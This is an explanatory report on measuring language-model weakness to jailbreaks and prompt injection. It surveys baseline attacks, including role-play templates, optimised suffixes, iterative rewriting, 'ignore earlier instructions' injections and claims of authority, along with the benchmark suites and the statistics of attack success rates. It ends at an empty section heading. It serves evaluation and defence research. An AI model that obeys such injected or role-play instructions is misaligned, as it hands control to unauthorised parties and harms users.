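# Attack baselines for testing language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection

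## What do these tests measure, and what is a baseline attack?

Large language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as agents that read email, browse the web and write code for people. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and to follow instructions only from people authorized to give them. This training sometimes fails. A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A *prompt injection* is text that gets a model to follow instructions from someone unauthorized, such as the author of a web page the model reads.

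Companies, universities and government institutes test models for weakness to jailbreaks and prompt injection, mostly by attacking a model many times and counting the successes. The count depends on which attacks they use, so a model that resists every attack in a two-year-old collection may still fail against one written last week. Testers therefore run some attacks only for comparison and call them baselines, though they use that word for several different things.

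### The parts of a test

In a harmless example of prompt injection, a company offers an assistant that summarises web pages. The model inside it is the *target model*. Before any conversation begins, the company gives the model standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, to summarise what the user asks for and keep it short. A user asks for a summary of a page about growing tomatoes. The page's author has put a line in the footer asking language models to include the word "teapot" in whatever they write. The attacker's *goal* is to get the word into the summary, the line in the footer is the *attack*, and the summary is the *response*. A *judge*, which can be a person, a program or another model, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Here, a program that searches the summary for "teapot" would be enough.

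A jailbreak test has the same parts. Suppose the goal is to get the full text of a copyrighted children's book. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, gives this as an example of a request to decline. A user who asks plainly gets an apology and an offer of a summary. The user then asks the model to play a storyteller who knows the book by heart, and the model responds with a recital. Judging is harder this time, because someone has to decide whether the recital is the book or an imitation. In older work on image classifiers, an attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that with free text, whether an output is harmful becomes partly a matter of opinion.

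The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of goals, or of attempts, that the judge marks as successes. The two shares are equal when each goal gets one attempt but can differ widely when it gets several, so evaluators must state which one they report.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact notation for this. P is the plain request, τ is whatever the attacker does to it, L is the target system with all its settings, and J is the judge. An attempt succeeds when J(L(τ(P)); P) = 1, and the simplest ASR is the average of J over a set of requests. The judge gets the original P along with the response because the attacker wants an answer to the plain request, however much τ changes it. L's settings include the system prompt and the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Changing either one makes L a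 different system for the purposes of the test.

### Whose instruction counts

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled by the application with a role. In OpenAI's scheme, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, assistant messages from the model itself, and tool messages from programs that the model calls, such as a browser fetching a page. Many writers, and this report, use "system prompt" for both system and developer messages. The role determines which instruction the model should follow when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order, from highest priority to lowest, as system, developer, user, tool, and illustrates it with a maths tutor. If the developer has told the model not to give answers away and a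 student asks for just the answer, the model should follow the developer's instruction and help the student start the factoring.

Tool output comes last and has no authority by default. Under the *Model Spec*, a model must treat any instruction it finds there as information. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) has the same rule for search results, documents and other "conversational inputs". If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but act on the guidance of the people it is working for.

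The tomato case shows why. The user wanted a summary of a page that someone else wrote, and anyone can publish a web page. The user may not have read it and cannot have meant to give its author control of the assistant.

However, nothing in the construction of a language model enforces the rule. In its classification of attacks on AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses of these applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. It likens this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old way of attacking databases. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), tells designers to assume that a model is "inherently confusable". Role labels help only to the extent that training has taught the model to respect them, which may be limited. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine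 Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), a small study on a few common tasks, researchers wrapped untrusted text in a mock tool call to mark it as untrustworthy. They saw no evidence of a benefit, and the wrapping often made results worse. They guess that this is because the role label has to convey both where the text came from and how far to trust it.

The rule also has exceptions, and a test has to get them right. A programmer who asks a coding assistant for a new feature usually wants it to follow the instruction file in the project folder, even though that file also arrives as tool output. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test built around conflicting instructions, distinguishes content supplied for a task from authority delegated to govern the task. If the system prompt tells an assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker, the assistant should obey it, but a document gains no authority just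 by claiming to contain an authoritative decision. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) goes further and argues that no message is inherently an instruction or inherently data. An email is content to report when the user wants a summary, but the same email can carry a directive in another context. A tester who scores a model as hijacked is therefore also judging what the user authorised.

Prompt injection has two forms. In *indirect* injection, a third party puts the text in content that the model reads, like the line in the tomato page. NIST observes that the user is often the victim. In *direct* injection, the user types the text to try to override the application's rules, as the student does by telling the maths tutor to disregard its instructions.

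Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, and people often use the terms interchangeably, which the programmer Simon Willison complained about in 2024. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) distinguish them most clearly in *SoK*, a survey of how injections work. They define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's own safety training, and an injection as an attack on the instructions of an application or its user. Making a translation tool write computer code is only an injection, because it breaks the tool's rules but no safety policy. If someone sends a role-play trick to a model with no system prompt, that is only a jailbreak, because there are no instructions to override. Many attacks are both. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) separates indirect injection more sharply from the other two. Jailbreakers and direct injectors are authenticated users asking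 for something out of bounds, whereas the author of the tomato page has no standing in the conversation.

### Four things called a baseline

The simplest kind of baseline is a run with no attack, called a *benign control*. The tester removes the footer line from the page, asks for the summary again and checks whether the word appears. This shows how often the "success" event happens without an attack. In a summary of an article about tomatoes, "teapot" would almost never appear, but "water" might appear most of the time. Jailbreak testers can do something similar by running answers to harmless questions through the judge. This would be worth doing because, according to Rando and colleagues, many automated judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless.

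Other testers mean the *unframed attack*, which is the request or injected command as it stands, with no persona, story or link to the task. In the notation above, this is the case where τ changes nothing. A *framed attack* places the same request or command inside a persona, a scenario, a claim of authority or an apparent step of the task. A *role-play template* is a reusable framed attack that asks the model to play a character or continue a fiction, with a slot for any request.

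A baseline attack is a standard, known attack that researchers use for comparison. They measure a new attack against it, or test whether a new defence can withstand it, and the same text may serve both purposes. A weak baseline makes both new attacks and new defences look stronger than they are, because it is easy to beat and easy to withstand.

(OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy work has yet another usage, in which the "baseline" is the model before the extra training. That is a baseline model, and it says nothing about which attacks the testers chose.)

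An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A tester collects 100 web pages, each containing a command to include one ordinary word in the summary. The tester tries each page once per condition, then repeats all the trials with a defence switched on.

| Run | Successes out of 100, no defence | Successes out of 100, with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Benign control | 10 | 10 |
| Unframed attack | 14 | 11 |
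| Standard known attack | 38 | 12 |
| New attack | 40 | 36 |

The new attack has an ASR of 40%, four times that of the benign control, so it clearly has some effect. It also looks strong beside the unframed attack, especially after subtracting the ten pages where the word would have appeared anyway, which leaves 30 successes for the new attack and four for the unframed one. But it beats the standard known attack by only two pages in a hundred, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A paper could report any one of these comparisons accurately.

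The defence's measured effect also depends on the attack. Against the known attack, it cuts successes from 38 to 12, nearly the level with no attack. Against the unframed attack, it cuts them only from 14 to 11 and appears ineffective, though there was little for it to stop. It barely works against the new attack, so a team that tested only the known attack would report in good faith that the defence succeeded.

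### The attacker, and what the rate describes

The most important comparison depends on which attacker the tester is worried about. A *threat model* describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. The attacker who wrote the tomato page wants a word to appear in a summary, can edit one web page, cannot see the system prompt or type into the chat, and perhaps gets only one try. NIST's classification covers most of the ways attackers can differ. Some can only send queries to a model, while others control a resource the model will read or can alter the model itself. Their knowledge ranges from full access to the model's internals ("white-box") to almost nothing ("black-box"). The *attempt budget* is the number of tries and the amount of computation an attacker is allowed per goal.

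In research on image classifiers, a typical threat model let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255, so methods could be compared under the same constraint. Rando and colleagues note that work on language models almost always lets the attacker write anything. This allows trivial attacks, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage that the user supplied, which produces harmful output without revealing a new weakness.

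The threat model also covers when attacks are written or revised. A *static attack set* contains attacks fixed before the tester has seen the model or defence under test. It is easy to rerun and lets testers use the same attacks on every model. An *adaptive attack* is one that someone revises in response to a specific model or defence. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported results for both kinds against an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released in October 2024 and long since superseded. The tests used AgentDojo, a public framework in which an agent with simulated tools carries out an ordinary task and encounters planted instructions along the way. The strongest of the framework's stock attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and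 the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the best attack succeeded 81% of the time.

Both figures describe the same model, and they differ because the procedures differed. Every ASR depends on the goals, the attacks, the settings, the judge and the rule for combining results. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team whose new jailbreak scores 0.65 where a rival scores 0.40. Those scores indisputably describe those particular runs. To conclude that the new method is better, the team also needs, among other things, a reason to think the result extends to goals and attacks it did not try, and a definition of success worth measuring. For example, a tester could define bad behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it without error, but the result would not measure safety.

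The same complaint applies to the tomato test. The stray word stands in for something worse, but the ASR alone doesn't show whether a model that adds a word would also forward the user's files. CAISI had a similar problem with five injected tasks that were more serious, ranging from sending an innocuous email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded much more often and others, including mass data theft, much less often. The total counts sending an innocuous email and giving away a company's files as one success each.

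## Which attack designs are used as baselines?

Most researchers start from attack designs that others have published, which take few resources to run and let readers compare papers. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, however, wrote their strongest attack for one particular model. Each published design assumes a certain kind of attacker, so a design that works well for one research question may be useless for another.

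### Jailbreak designs

A jailbreak attacker chooses the request and writes the whole message, so they always know the task. Jailbreak designs differ in cost and in how much access to the model they need.

The baseline that takes the least effort is the unmodified request. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the baseline for 17 jailbreaks. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a public suite of harmful requests and attacks, also includes it. This baseline is not quite neutral. Mazeika and colleagues note that their plain requests often suggest malicious intent, so a reworded request could succeed more often just because it sounds less malicious.

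Role-play and fictional templates take little more effort. People posted them online in large numbers in 2023, and a researcher only has to insert each request. In persuasive rewording, a second model rewrites the request using a list of persuasion strategies. Translation puts the request into another language, often one that is rare in training data. A tester can prepare all of these attacks without seeing any responses from the target model.

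In another design, the attacker opens with invented exchanges as examples of an assistant complying, then adds the real request. HarmBench's "few-shot" method is different because it shows examples to the model that writes the attacks, not to the target.

Machine-optimised suffixes are strings, often gibberish, that a program adds to the end of a request. The best known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), swaps tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps the swaps that make the target model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. GCG needs the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to choose the swaps. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on a data-centre chip to produce one attack on a small model.

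Iterative rewriting works without access to the target model's weights. An attacking model proposes a prompt, reads the target's response and tries again. Two common versions are PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). TAP explores several lines of revision at once and drops the weak ones. In *JailbreakBench*, another public suite, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) report that PAIR used 34 queries per goal on average against Vicuna, an early open chat model, while GCG used 256,000.

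Human testers also read the model's responses and revise their attacks, but they are expensive and hard to scale. A downloadable suite can't include human testers. HarmBench's "human jailbreaks" are a fixed set of templates that people posted online.

| Jailbreak design | Access it assumes | Expense per goal | What it can show as a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | Chat | One query | How often the model complies when simply asked |
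| Role-play template | Chat | One query per template | Whether a known, reusable trick still works |
| Persuasive rewording | Chat | A few queries and a second model | Whether refusal depends on phrasing |
| Translation | Chat | One query and a translator | Whether refusal training carries over to other languages |
| Worked examples | Chat with a generous length limit | One long query | Whether refusals survive a display of compliance |
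| Optimised suffix | Weights of the target, or of a similar open model | Minutes to hours of computing | What an attacker with the weights could do |
| Iterative rewriting | Repeated queries | Tens of queries and an attacking model | What a cheap automated attacker could do |
| Human testers | Repeated queries | Skilled labour | What a determined person could find |

### Injection designs

An attacker using indirect prompt injection controls much less. In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) describe an application that joins an instruction s to data x and sends the model s ⊕ x, where ⊕ means "followed by". The attacker cannot change s, but can replace x with a doctored version, x̃. In the designs they tested, x̃ is the original data, followed by connecting text and then the attacker's command. The designs differ only in the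 connecting text.

The simplest prompt injection baseline is a plain command with nothing added. The other designs add special characters such as line breaks, a demand to ignore earlier instructions, or a false sign that the task is finished. Liu and colleagues contributed a combined attack that uses all three. They assumed an attacker who knows that a language model will read the data but does not know which model or what instructions it has. This assumption fits someone who plants a command in a web page.

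Two other designs can require the attacker to know more. In a claim of authority, the attacker presents the command as coming from the user, an administrator or the system itself, and may need to know the right name. The attacker can also word the command as part of the task, but it then has to fit the user's request, which an outsider can often only guess.

| Injection design | What the attacker must know | What it can show as a baseline |
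|---|---|---|
| Plain command | That a model will read the text | Whether the model obeys instructions it finds in data |
| Special characters | The same | Whether layout alone can make data pass for an instruction |
| "Ignore earlier instructions" | The same | Whether the model resists the most familiar wording |
| False sign of completion | Nothing more for a generic version; the task for a convincing one | Whether the model can tell a real end of task from a fake one |
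| Claim of authority | Whom to impersonate, sometimes by name | Whether a claimed identity wins obedience |
| Combination | Whatever its parts require | Whether a defence copes with several tricks at once |
| Command worded as part of the task | What the user asked for | Whether the model can separate the user's task from a stranger's additions |

All of these need somewhere to put the text, and none takes much effort to write. Automated search requires more computation. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapts GCG and TAP to attack agents. It treats access to the model and knowledge of the user's task separately, since an attacker may have either without the other. When the attacker knew the exact task, a run on a high-end chip took about 1.5 hours with GCG and about 0.6 hours with TAP. Searching for one injection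 that would work across many tasks took 21.9 hours with GCG and 2.4 hours with TAP.

One evaluation of GCG compared it with two simple baselines, the plain command and the same command surrounded by as many random characters as GCG was allowed to add. The random version tests whether GCG's search for characters works better than choosing them at random.

### What the public suites contain

Many of the field's defaults come from four suites released in 2024, two for jailbreaks and two for injections. HarmBench has the widest range, with 510 harmful requests and 18 attack methods, including the unmodified request, existing jailbreak templates, persuasion, several kinds of optimised suffix and iterative rewriting. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful goals, each matched with a harmless request on the same topic, and only four attacks: GCG, PAIR, the most popular template from the website Jailbreak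 Chat, and a hand-written prompt improved by random search.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker commands, which makes 1,054 cases. Each case has a "base" version with a plain command and an "enhanced" version that adds a fixed demand to ignore previous instructions. The addition nearly doubled the success rate against an agent built on GPT-4 but cut it from 11.4% to 3.4% against one built on Claude 2, so the "enhanced" version is not always the stronger attack.

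The fourth suite is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which CAISI used in its tests. It contains 629 cases built around simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat. The default attack poses as a message from the user and tells the agent to do the attacker's task before the original one. The paper compares this attack with a demand to ignore instructions, InjecAgent's wording and a command written as a to-do item. It also reports a combined score that uses the most successful of the four attacks for each case.

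Debenedetti and colleagues meant other researchers to add their own attacks, and did not want any of this to become a fixed test. They argued that existing injections were generic and that it is easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack.

### How the defaults spread

Before the suites existed, jailbreak papers were almost impossible to compare. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work, and the papers rarely tested the same methods. Shared, downloadable suites solved this problem, and researchers adopted them quickly. Chao and colleagues report that within two months of JailbreakBench's preliminary release, other researchers were already using parts of it, including the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5.

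The standard set of injection attacks came from Liu and colleagues, who asked researchers to test future defences against their five attacks as a "minimal baseline". Many researchers have since used these attacks. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) adopted all five, and *TopicAttack* (2025) used them as baselines for a new attack. In August 2026, *BASIS*, by Qin, Zhu and colleagues, tested a defence on the same five plus one more, with three wordings of each.

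Two papers can list the same baseline but use different attack text. In *StruQ* (2024), one "escape character" attack uses characters that imitate deleting the earlier text. The attack of that name in TopicAttack uses spacing and line breaks to set the command apart. StruQ also draws its "ignore" attack at random from ten wordings, while InjecAgent uses a single fixed wording.

One design cannot substitute for the other four, because their relative success depends on the model. *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024) reports results for all five designs on three small models. Special characters were the most successful design on Llama 3 8B but the least successful on its successor, Llama 3.1 8B. Liu and colleagues found their combined attack the strongest overall, but it was not the most successful on either Llama model.

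Governments helped establish AgentDojo as a baseline. In February 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute published *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified copy that fixed bugs, removed some poor tasks and added new ones, including mass data theft. Results from the two versions are therefore not strictly comparable.

All four suites are old by the standards of 2026, and the models their creators tested are even older. Recent papers treat the suites partly as history. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) places InjecAgent and AgentDojo at the point when evaluators began to separate the user's task from the attacker's aim, before later suites turned to realistic web browsing. *NetInjectBench* (2026) calls both influential but says the field is still changing quickly. A 2026 review, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, still recommends HarmBench for repeated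 rounds of safety training in which attacks and defences develop together.

Researchers also reuse existing tasks and scoring but replace the attacks. Hofer and colleagues ran their own searches for attacks on 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo. *StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer suite with longer tasks, to test a model that screens an agent's actions. AgentDyn includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can't pass by ignoring everything it reads.

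Qin and colleagues kept the old injections and added two adaptive attacks that had access to their defence's internal scores. Their results show why the old injections are still useful but not enough on their own. When the application's instructions were worded most defensively, none of 500 old-style injections succeeded against Qwen3-8B on a sentiment-labelling task, even with the defence off, so the defence had nothing to prevent. But with a bare instruction to summarise, all but one of 500 succeeded against the larger Qwen3-32B.

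### What makes a comparison fair

A baseline should assume the same attacker as the attack it is compared with. JailbreakBench mixes two kinds of attacker in its results for GCG, which needs access to a model's weights. Chao and colleagues ran GCG directly on Vicuna and Llama 2, but for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they had to reuse suffixes found on Vicuna. In the same table row, GCG scores 80% on Vicuna and 4% on GPT-4. GPT-4 may well be tougher, but these scores can't show by how much, because only the attack on Vicuna used the target's weights.

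Attack wordings must also be compared on the same goals. AgentDojo's default message succeeded in 92% of the workplace-chat cases against GPT-4o, but it never succeeded at one travel goal that required the agent both to book an expensive hotel and to email out the user's personal details. A researcher could therefore make almost any wording look better than another by giving it easier goals.

Equal tuning is harder to arrange because effort is measured in different units for different designs. Chu and colleagues allowed up to 50 revisions per question for methods in which another model revises the prompt, and 500 optimisation steps for GCG. A fixed template or a translation has no steps to count. Chao and colleagues did not report query counts for hand-written attacks, since it was unclear how to count them. Their count for the random-search attack, an average of two queries against Vicuna,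 leaves out the work of finding the attack's reusable starting point.

Replacing a model that an attack relies on can also affect the attack's success rate. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the commercial models used by some methods with Mixtral, an open model, and acknowledged that this could weaken those attacks. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5 mini as the attacking model, the success rate of their general-purpose TAP injections against a small open model fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. A researcher who ran a rival's method with a cheaper model could therefore easily outperform it without having a better method.

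Choosing an attack message because it did well in earlier tests is also a form of tuning. Debenedetti and colleagues chose their default message this way after preliminary experiments, then compared it with other wordings, including two from earlier work. Some of its advantage over them may come from that selection. It would be fairer to give each design the same number of candidate wordings, pick the best wording for each on one set of goals, and test it on another set. HarmBench makes this possible by reserving 100 requests for development and 410 for the final test.

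A report should give the date of each attack it uses. JailbreakBench's public leaderboard does this, listing GCG under July 2023 and the Jailbreak Chat template under March 2023. A recent date can still mislead, because a new method may start from material that is years old. Chu and colleagues found that several automated methods that start from hand-written templates succeed and fail on much the same models as the templates do.

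### An injection that knows the user's name

AgentDojo's default attack message includes the user's first name and the model's name. Debenedetti and colleagues tested versions with no names, correct names and wrong names against GPT-4o. The attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases with no names, 46.1% with the correct user name (about two more cases out of 629), and 47.7% with both names correct. A wrong user name reduced the success rate to 23.2%.

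This is a fair test of the value of a name, because the goals, the model and the rest of the wording stayed the same. The same difference in knowledge would make a test of something else unfair. If a researcher invents a new framing, puts the user's name in it and compares it with a plain command that lacks the name, any gap in results could come from the framing or the name. To test the framing, the researcher should put the name in both prompts or in neither.

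Which of those is right depends on the attacker. A colleague sending a malicious email knows the recipient's name. Whoever wrote the tomato page is addressing every visitor and would have to guess. On these figures, a guess would have to be right about 99% of the time just to match leaving the name out, so the nameless version is the right baseline for a public web page. A team that runs AgentDojo's default unchanged is testing an attacker who knows both names, even if the team doesn't report this. On GPT-4o this made a difference of less than two percentage points, but that may not hold for a different model or for an injection built around the user's exact request.

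### A 2023 template on a 2026 model

Suppose a researcher compares a new jailbreak with the Jailbreak Chat template from March 2023 on a model released this year. The new attack succeeds on 60% of goals and the template on none. Both need only a chat window and were tested on the same goals, but the comparison favors the new attack because developers have had more than three years to train against the template and no time to train against the new attack.

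A 0% success rate reported for this template may not hold in other tests. Chao and colleagues recorded success rates of 90% on Vicuna and 0% on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and thought OpenAI had probably patched its models against the template because it was so popular. A year later, Chu and colleagues reported 99% on GPT-3.5 and 62% on GPT-4. They used different questions, a different judge and possibly different versions of the models. The name "GPT-4" without a version and date does not identify which model was tested.

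Newer models are not always safer. In Chu and colleagues' tests, the template failed completely on Llama 3 (April 2024) and succeeded every time on DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024). Old injection tricks have had similarly mixed results. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) took one plain command to leak a secret, disguised it in many known ways and tried each version once. Of these versions, 72.4% worked on Grok 4 and none worked on GPT-5 nano, although both models were released in 2025.

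A developer can still run the old template to check that a known vulnerability remains fixed, and it is worth knowing if the template still works on a 2026 model. But it can't show that the new jailbreak is a better design, or that role-play no longer works. Testing those claims would require new role-play templates, written with as much effort as the new attack and tried on the same goals. If those succeed where the old one fails, the model has learned to refuse one famous text but is still vulnerable to similar ones.

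## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Even when two attacks are tested on the same model with the same goals and the same access, their success rates may not show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the problem with a medical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years, while 40% of patients on the standard drug survive for three. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show which drug is better, and a larger trial would not help. Medical researchers would be unlikely to make the mistake of comparing them, but Chouldechova and colleagues found versions of it in widely cited work on jailbreaks.

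They argue that two success rates are comparable if both estimate the same kind of quantity (*conceptual coherence*) and each measures it accurately (*measurement validity*). The drug trial fails the first condition. It would fail the second if the hospital had lost touch with some patients on the new drug and recorded them all as alive.

Using the same procedure for two measurements doesn't guarantee that they can be compared, and it isn't always necessary. If a developer trains its next model on the questions in a public test, the test no longer measures what it used to. By contrast, someone measuring toxic speech in Canada needs a single definition of toxic speech but different tests for English and French.

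### What a success rate estimates

Readers of an ASR usually want to know how often the attack would work on requests that nobody has tried yet. To pin this down, Chouldechova and colleagues define a *probabilistic threat model* with three parts:

M = (s, 𝒟, C)

The true standard of success is s, where s(R; P) is 1 if the response R to a plain request P is actually the behaviour the tester is worried about, and 0 otherwise. 𝒟 is the probability distribution over requests the attacker might want answered. C is the set of conditions, such as the attacker's access, knowledge and number of tries.

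Testers can't observe s or 𝒟, so they use a judge J as a stand-in for s and a finite list of requests as a stand-in for 𝒟. When each request gets one response, they use the average of J(L(τ(P)); P) over their list to estimate the probability that s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1 for a request P drawn from 𝒟.

If the request is for the full text of a copyrighted children's book, the standard s might be that the response reproduces at least a page of the real book. 𝒟 might include every copyrighted book that users ask for, or only the famous ones, which a model is more likely to have memorised. C might allow one question in a chat window or a thousand through an API. Two testers who choose differently will measure different things, even if both call the result the attack success rate. A judge that accepts any fluent story as the book would add a separate error.

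Papers also differ in how they turn several responses into one verdict, and they sometimes use the same name for different things. Chu and colleagues use "top-1" for an attack made separately for each request, while the paper that introduced GPTFuzzer, an automated method, uses it for the single wording that did best across all requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their success rate ambiguously and that the published code often omits the calculation.

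### The effect of extra tries

The number of tries is the condition that most easily makes two rates incomparable, and its effect follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that one try succeeds on a particular goal. The try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent and p stays the same, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

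1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% with 90 tries and 98% with 392. The rate rises because the attacker has more tries, even though the attack is no better. Independence is a reasonable assumption when a program sends the same request again in a fresh conversation, but it fails for iterative rewriting, where each prompt depends on the last response.

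The formula applies to one goal at a time. For a whole test, the any-of-K rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K over all the goals, so it depends on how p varies between goals. For example, two models could each have a single-try rate of 10%. On the first, the attack has a 10% chance of success on each try for every goal. On the second, it always succeeds for a tenth of the goals and never for the rest.

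| Tries per goal | Risk spread evenly over goals | Risk concentrated in a tenth of goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 10% |

These two cases are the extremes. Any other model with a single-try rate of 10% will have an any-of-10 rate between 10% and 65%, because more tries on a goal that has already succeeded don't raise the any-of-10 rate. A reader who is given only the single-try rate therefore can't tell how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed.

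Real models fall between the extremes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attacks on several commercial and open models, using 159 requests from HarmBench. For each individual request, the chance that every try had failed shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. Averaged over requests, that chance shrank much more slowly for most of the models, because a small share of requests had very low success probabilities. For example, a request with a success probability of one in ten thousand per try needs about 6,900 tries to reach an even chance of at least one success.

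In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to predict the any-of-N rate. They assume that the success probabilities of different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the any-of-N rate is then approximately 1 − cN^(−α), where c and α depend on the shape of the curve. When many goals have success probabilities close to zero, α is small and the rate rises slowly with N.

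With 100 tries per goal, the method predicted the any-of-1,000 rate with an average error of 1.66 percentage points across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. A simpler method, which puts each goal's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^K, was off by 12.04 points. The simpler method predicts a zero success rate for any goal with no successes in 100 tries, so it misses goals that succeed only with more tries.

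Which of two attacks ranks higher can depend on the number of tries allowed, because attacks distribute their successes differently. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. One adds suffixes written by a trained model, and the other makes random changes to the letters of the request. The suffixes did better on a single try, but the random changes had overtaken them by the 15th. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of goals and the suffixes on 75.2%, as scored by HarmBench's judge.

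*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal in a comparison of 11 published attacks with the same limit on calls to the target model. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for an attack based on random changes. After 100 calls, TAP had reached 91.5% and the other attack 96.0%. A paper that reported only one of these budgets could have ranked either attack first, depending on which budget it chose.

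Even a single-try success rate can be unreliable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 unmodified harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each at four temperatures. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. Some of these changes were only between a refusal and a partial answer. Judge noise alone also explained at least nine of the 81 requests whose label changed for one model at temperature zero. Still, a tester who tried each request once would have marked some as safe even though the model sometimes answered them.

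### Two published comparisons

Chouldechova and colleagues applied this reasoning to a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation. The method keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. On Llama 2 13B, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

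The two figures came from very different numbers of tries. For Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues drew 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. For GCG, they ran 500 optimisation steps on each request and then drew a single response with the final suffix. A request that succeeds once in a hundred tries would almost certainly count as a success for Generation Exploitation and a failure for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would count GCG as successful on a request if any of 392 suffixes from its 500 steps worked.

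This doesn't prove that GCG is the better attack. It means that the published numbers can't settle the question.

To find out how much the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 responses per request under every setting, and added some higher temperatures. On Llama 2 13B, the single-try rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all of them, but the any-of-49 rate climbed with temperature. At high temperatures many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others moved from practically no chance to a small one. A small chance is enough when an attacker gets 49 tries. The risk had become more evenly spread without growing much in total, which is the difference between the two imaginary models above. (On the smaller Llama 2 7B, the single-try rate did rise more noticeably with temperature.)

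Chouldechova and colleagues also re-examined Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues asked each of their 160 questions once without an attack, and this baseline scored 0.31 on Llama 2 7B. The best jailbreak, which combines a prompt template with a suffix found by random search, scored 0.88, with a reported spread of 0.04 either way. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain questions to the same model 50 times each at the very high temperature of 2.0, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the questions.

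So attackers might get most of the apparent benefit of the best jailbreak just by repeating their request. This conclusion is tentative because the two scores came from different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most responses. Many attackers also can't set the temperature to 2.0, including people using an ordinary chat application, although someone running an open model like Llama 2 can.

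It is also unclear how many tries the best jailbreak had. Chouldechova and colleagues treat its score as the best of about 50 tries. Chu and colleagues describe a limit of 50 revisions per question, but also say they generated one response for each candidate prompt. If only one final response counted, the plain questions got more tries than the jailbreak, an advantage similar to the one Generation Exploitation had in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

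### Why the plain request needs the same number of tries

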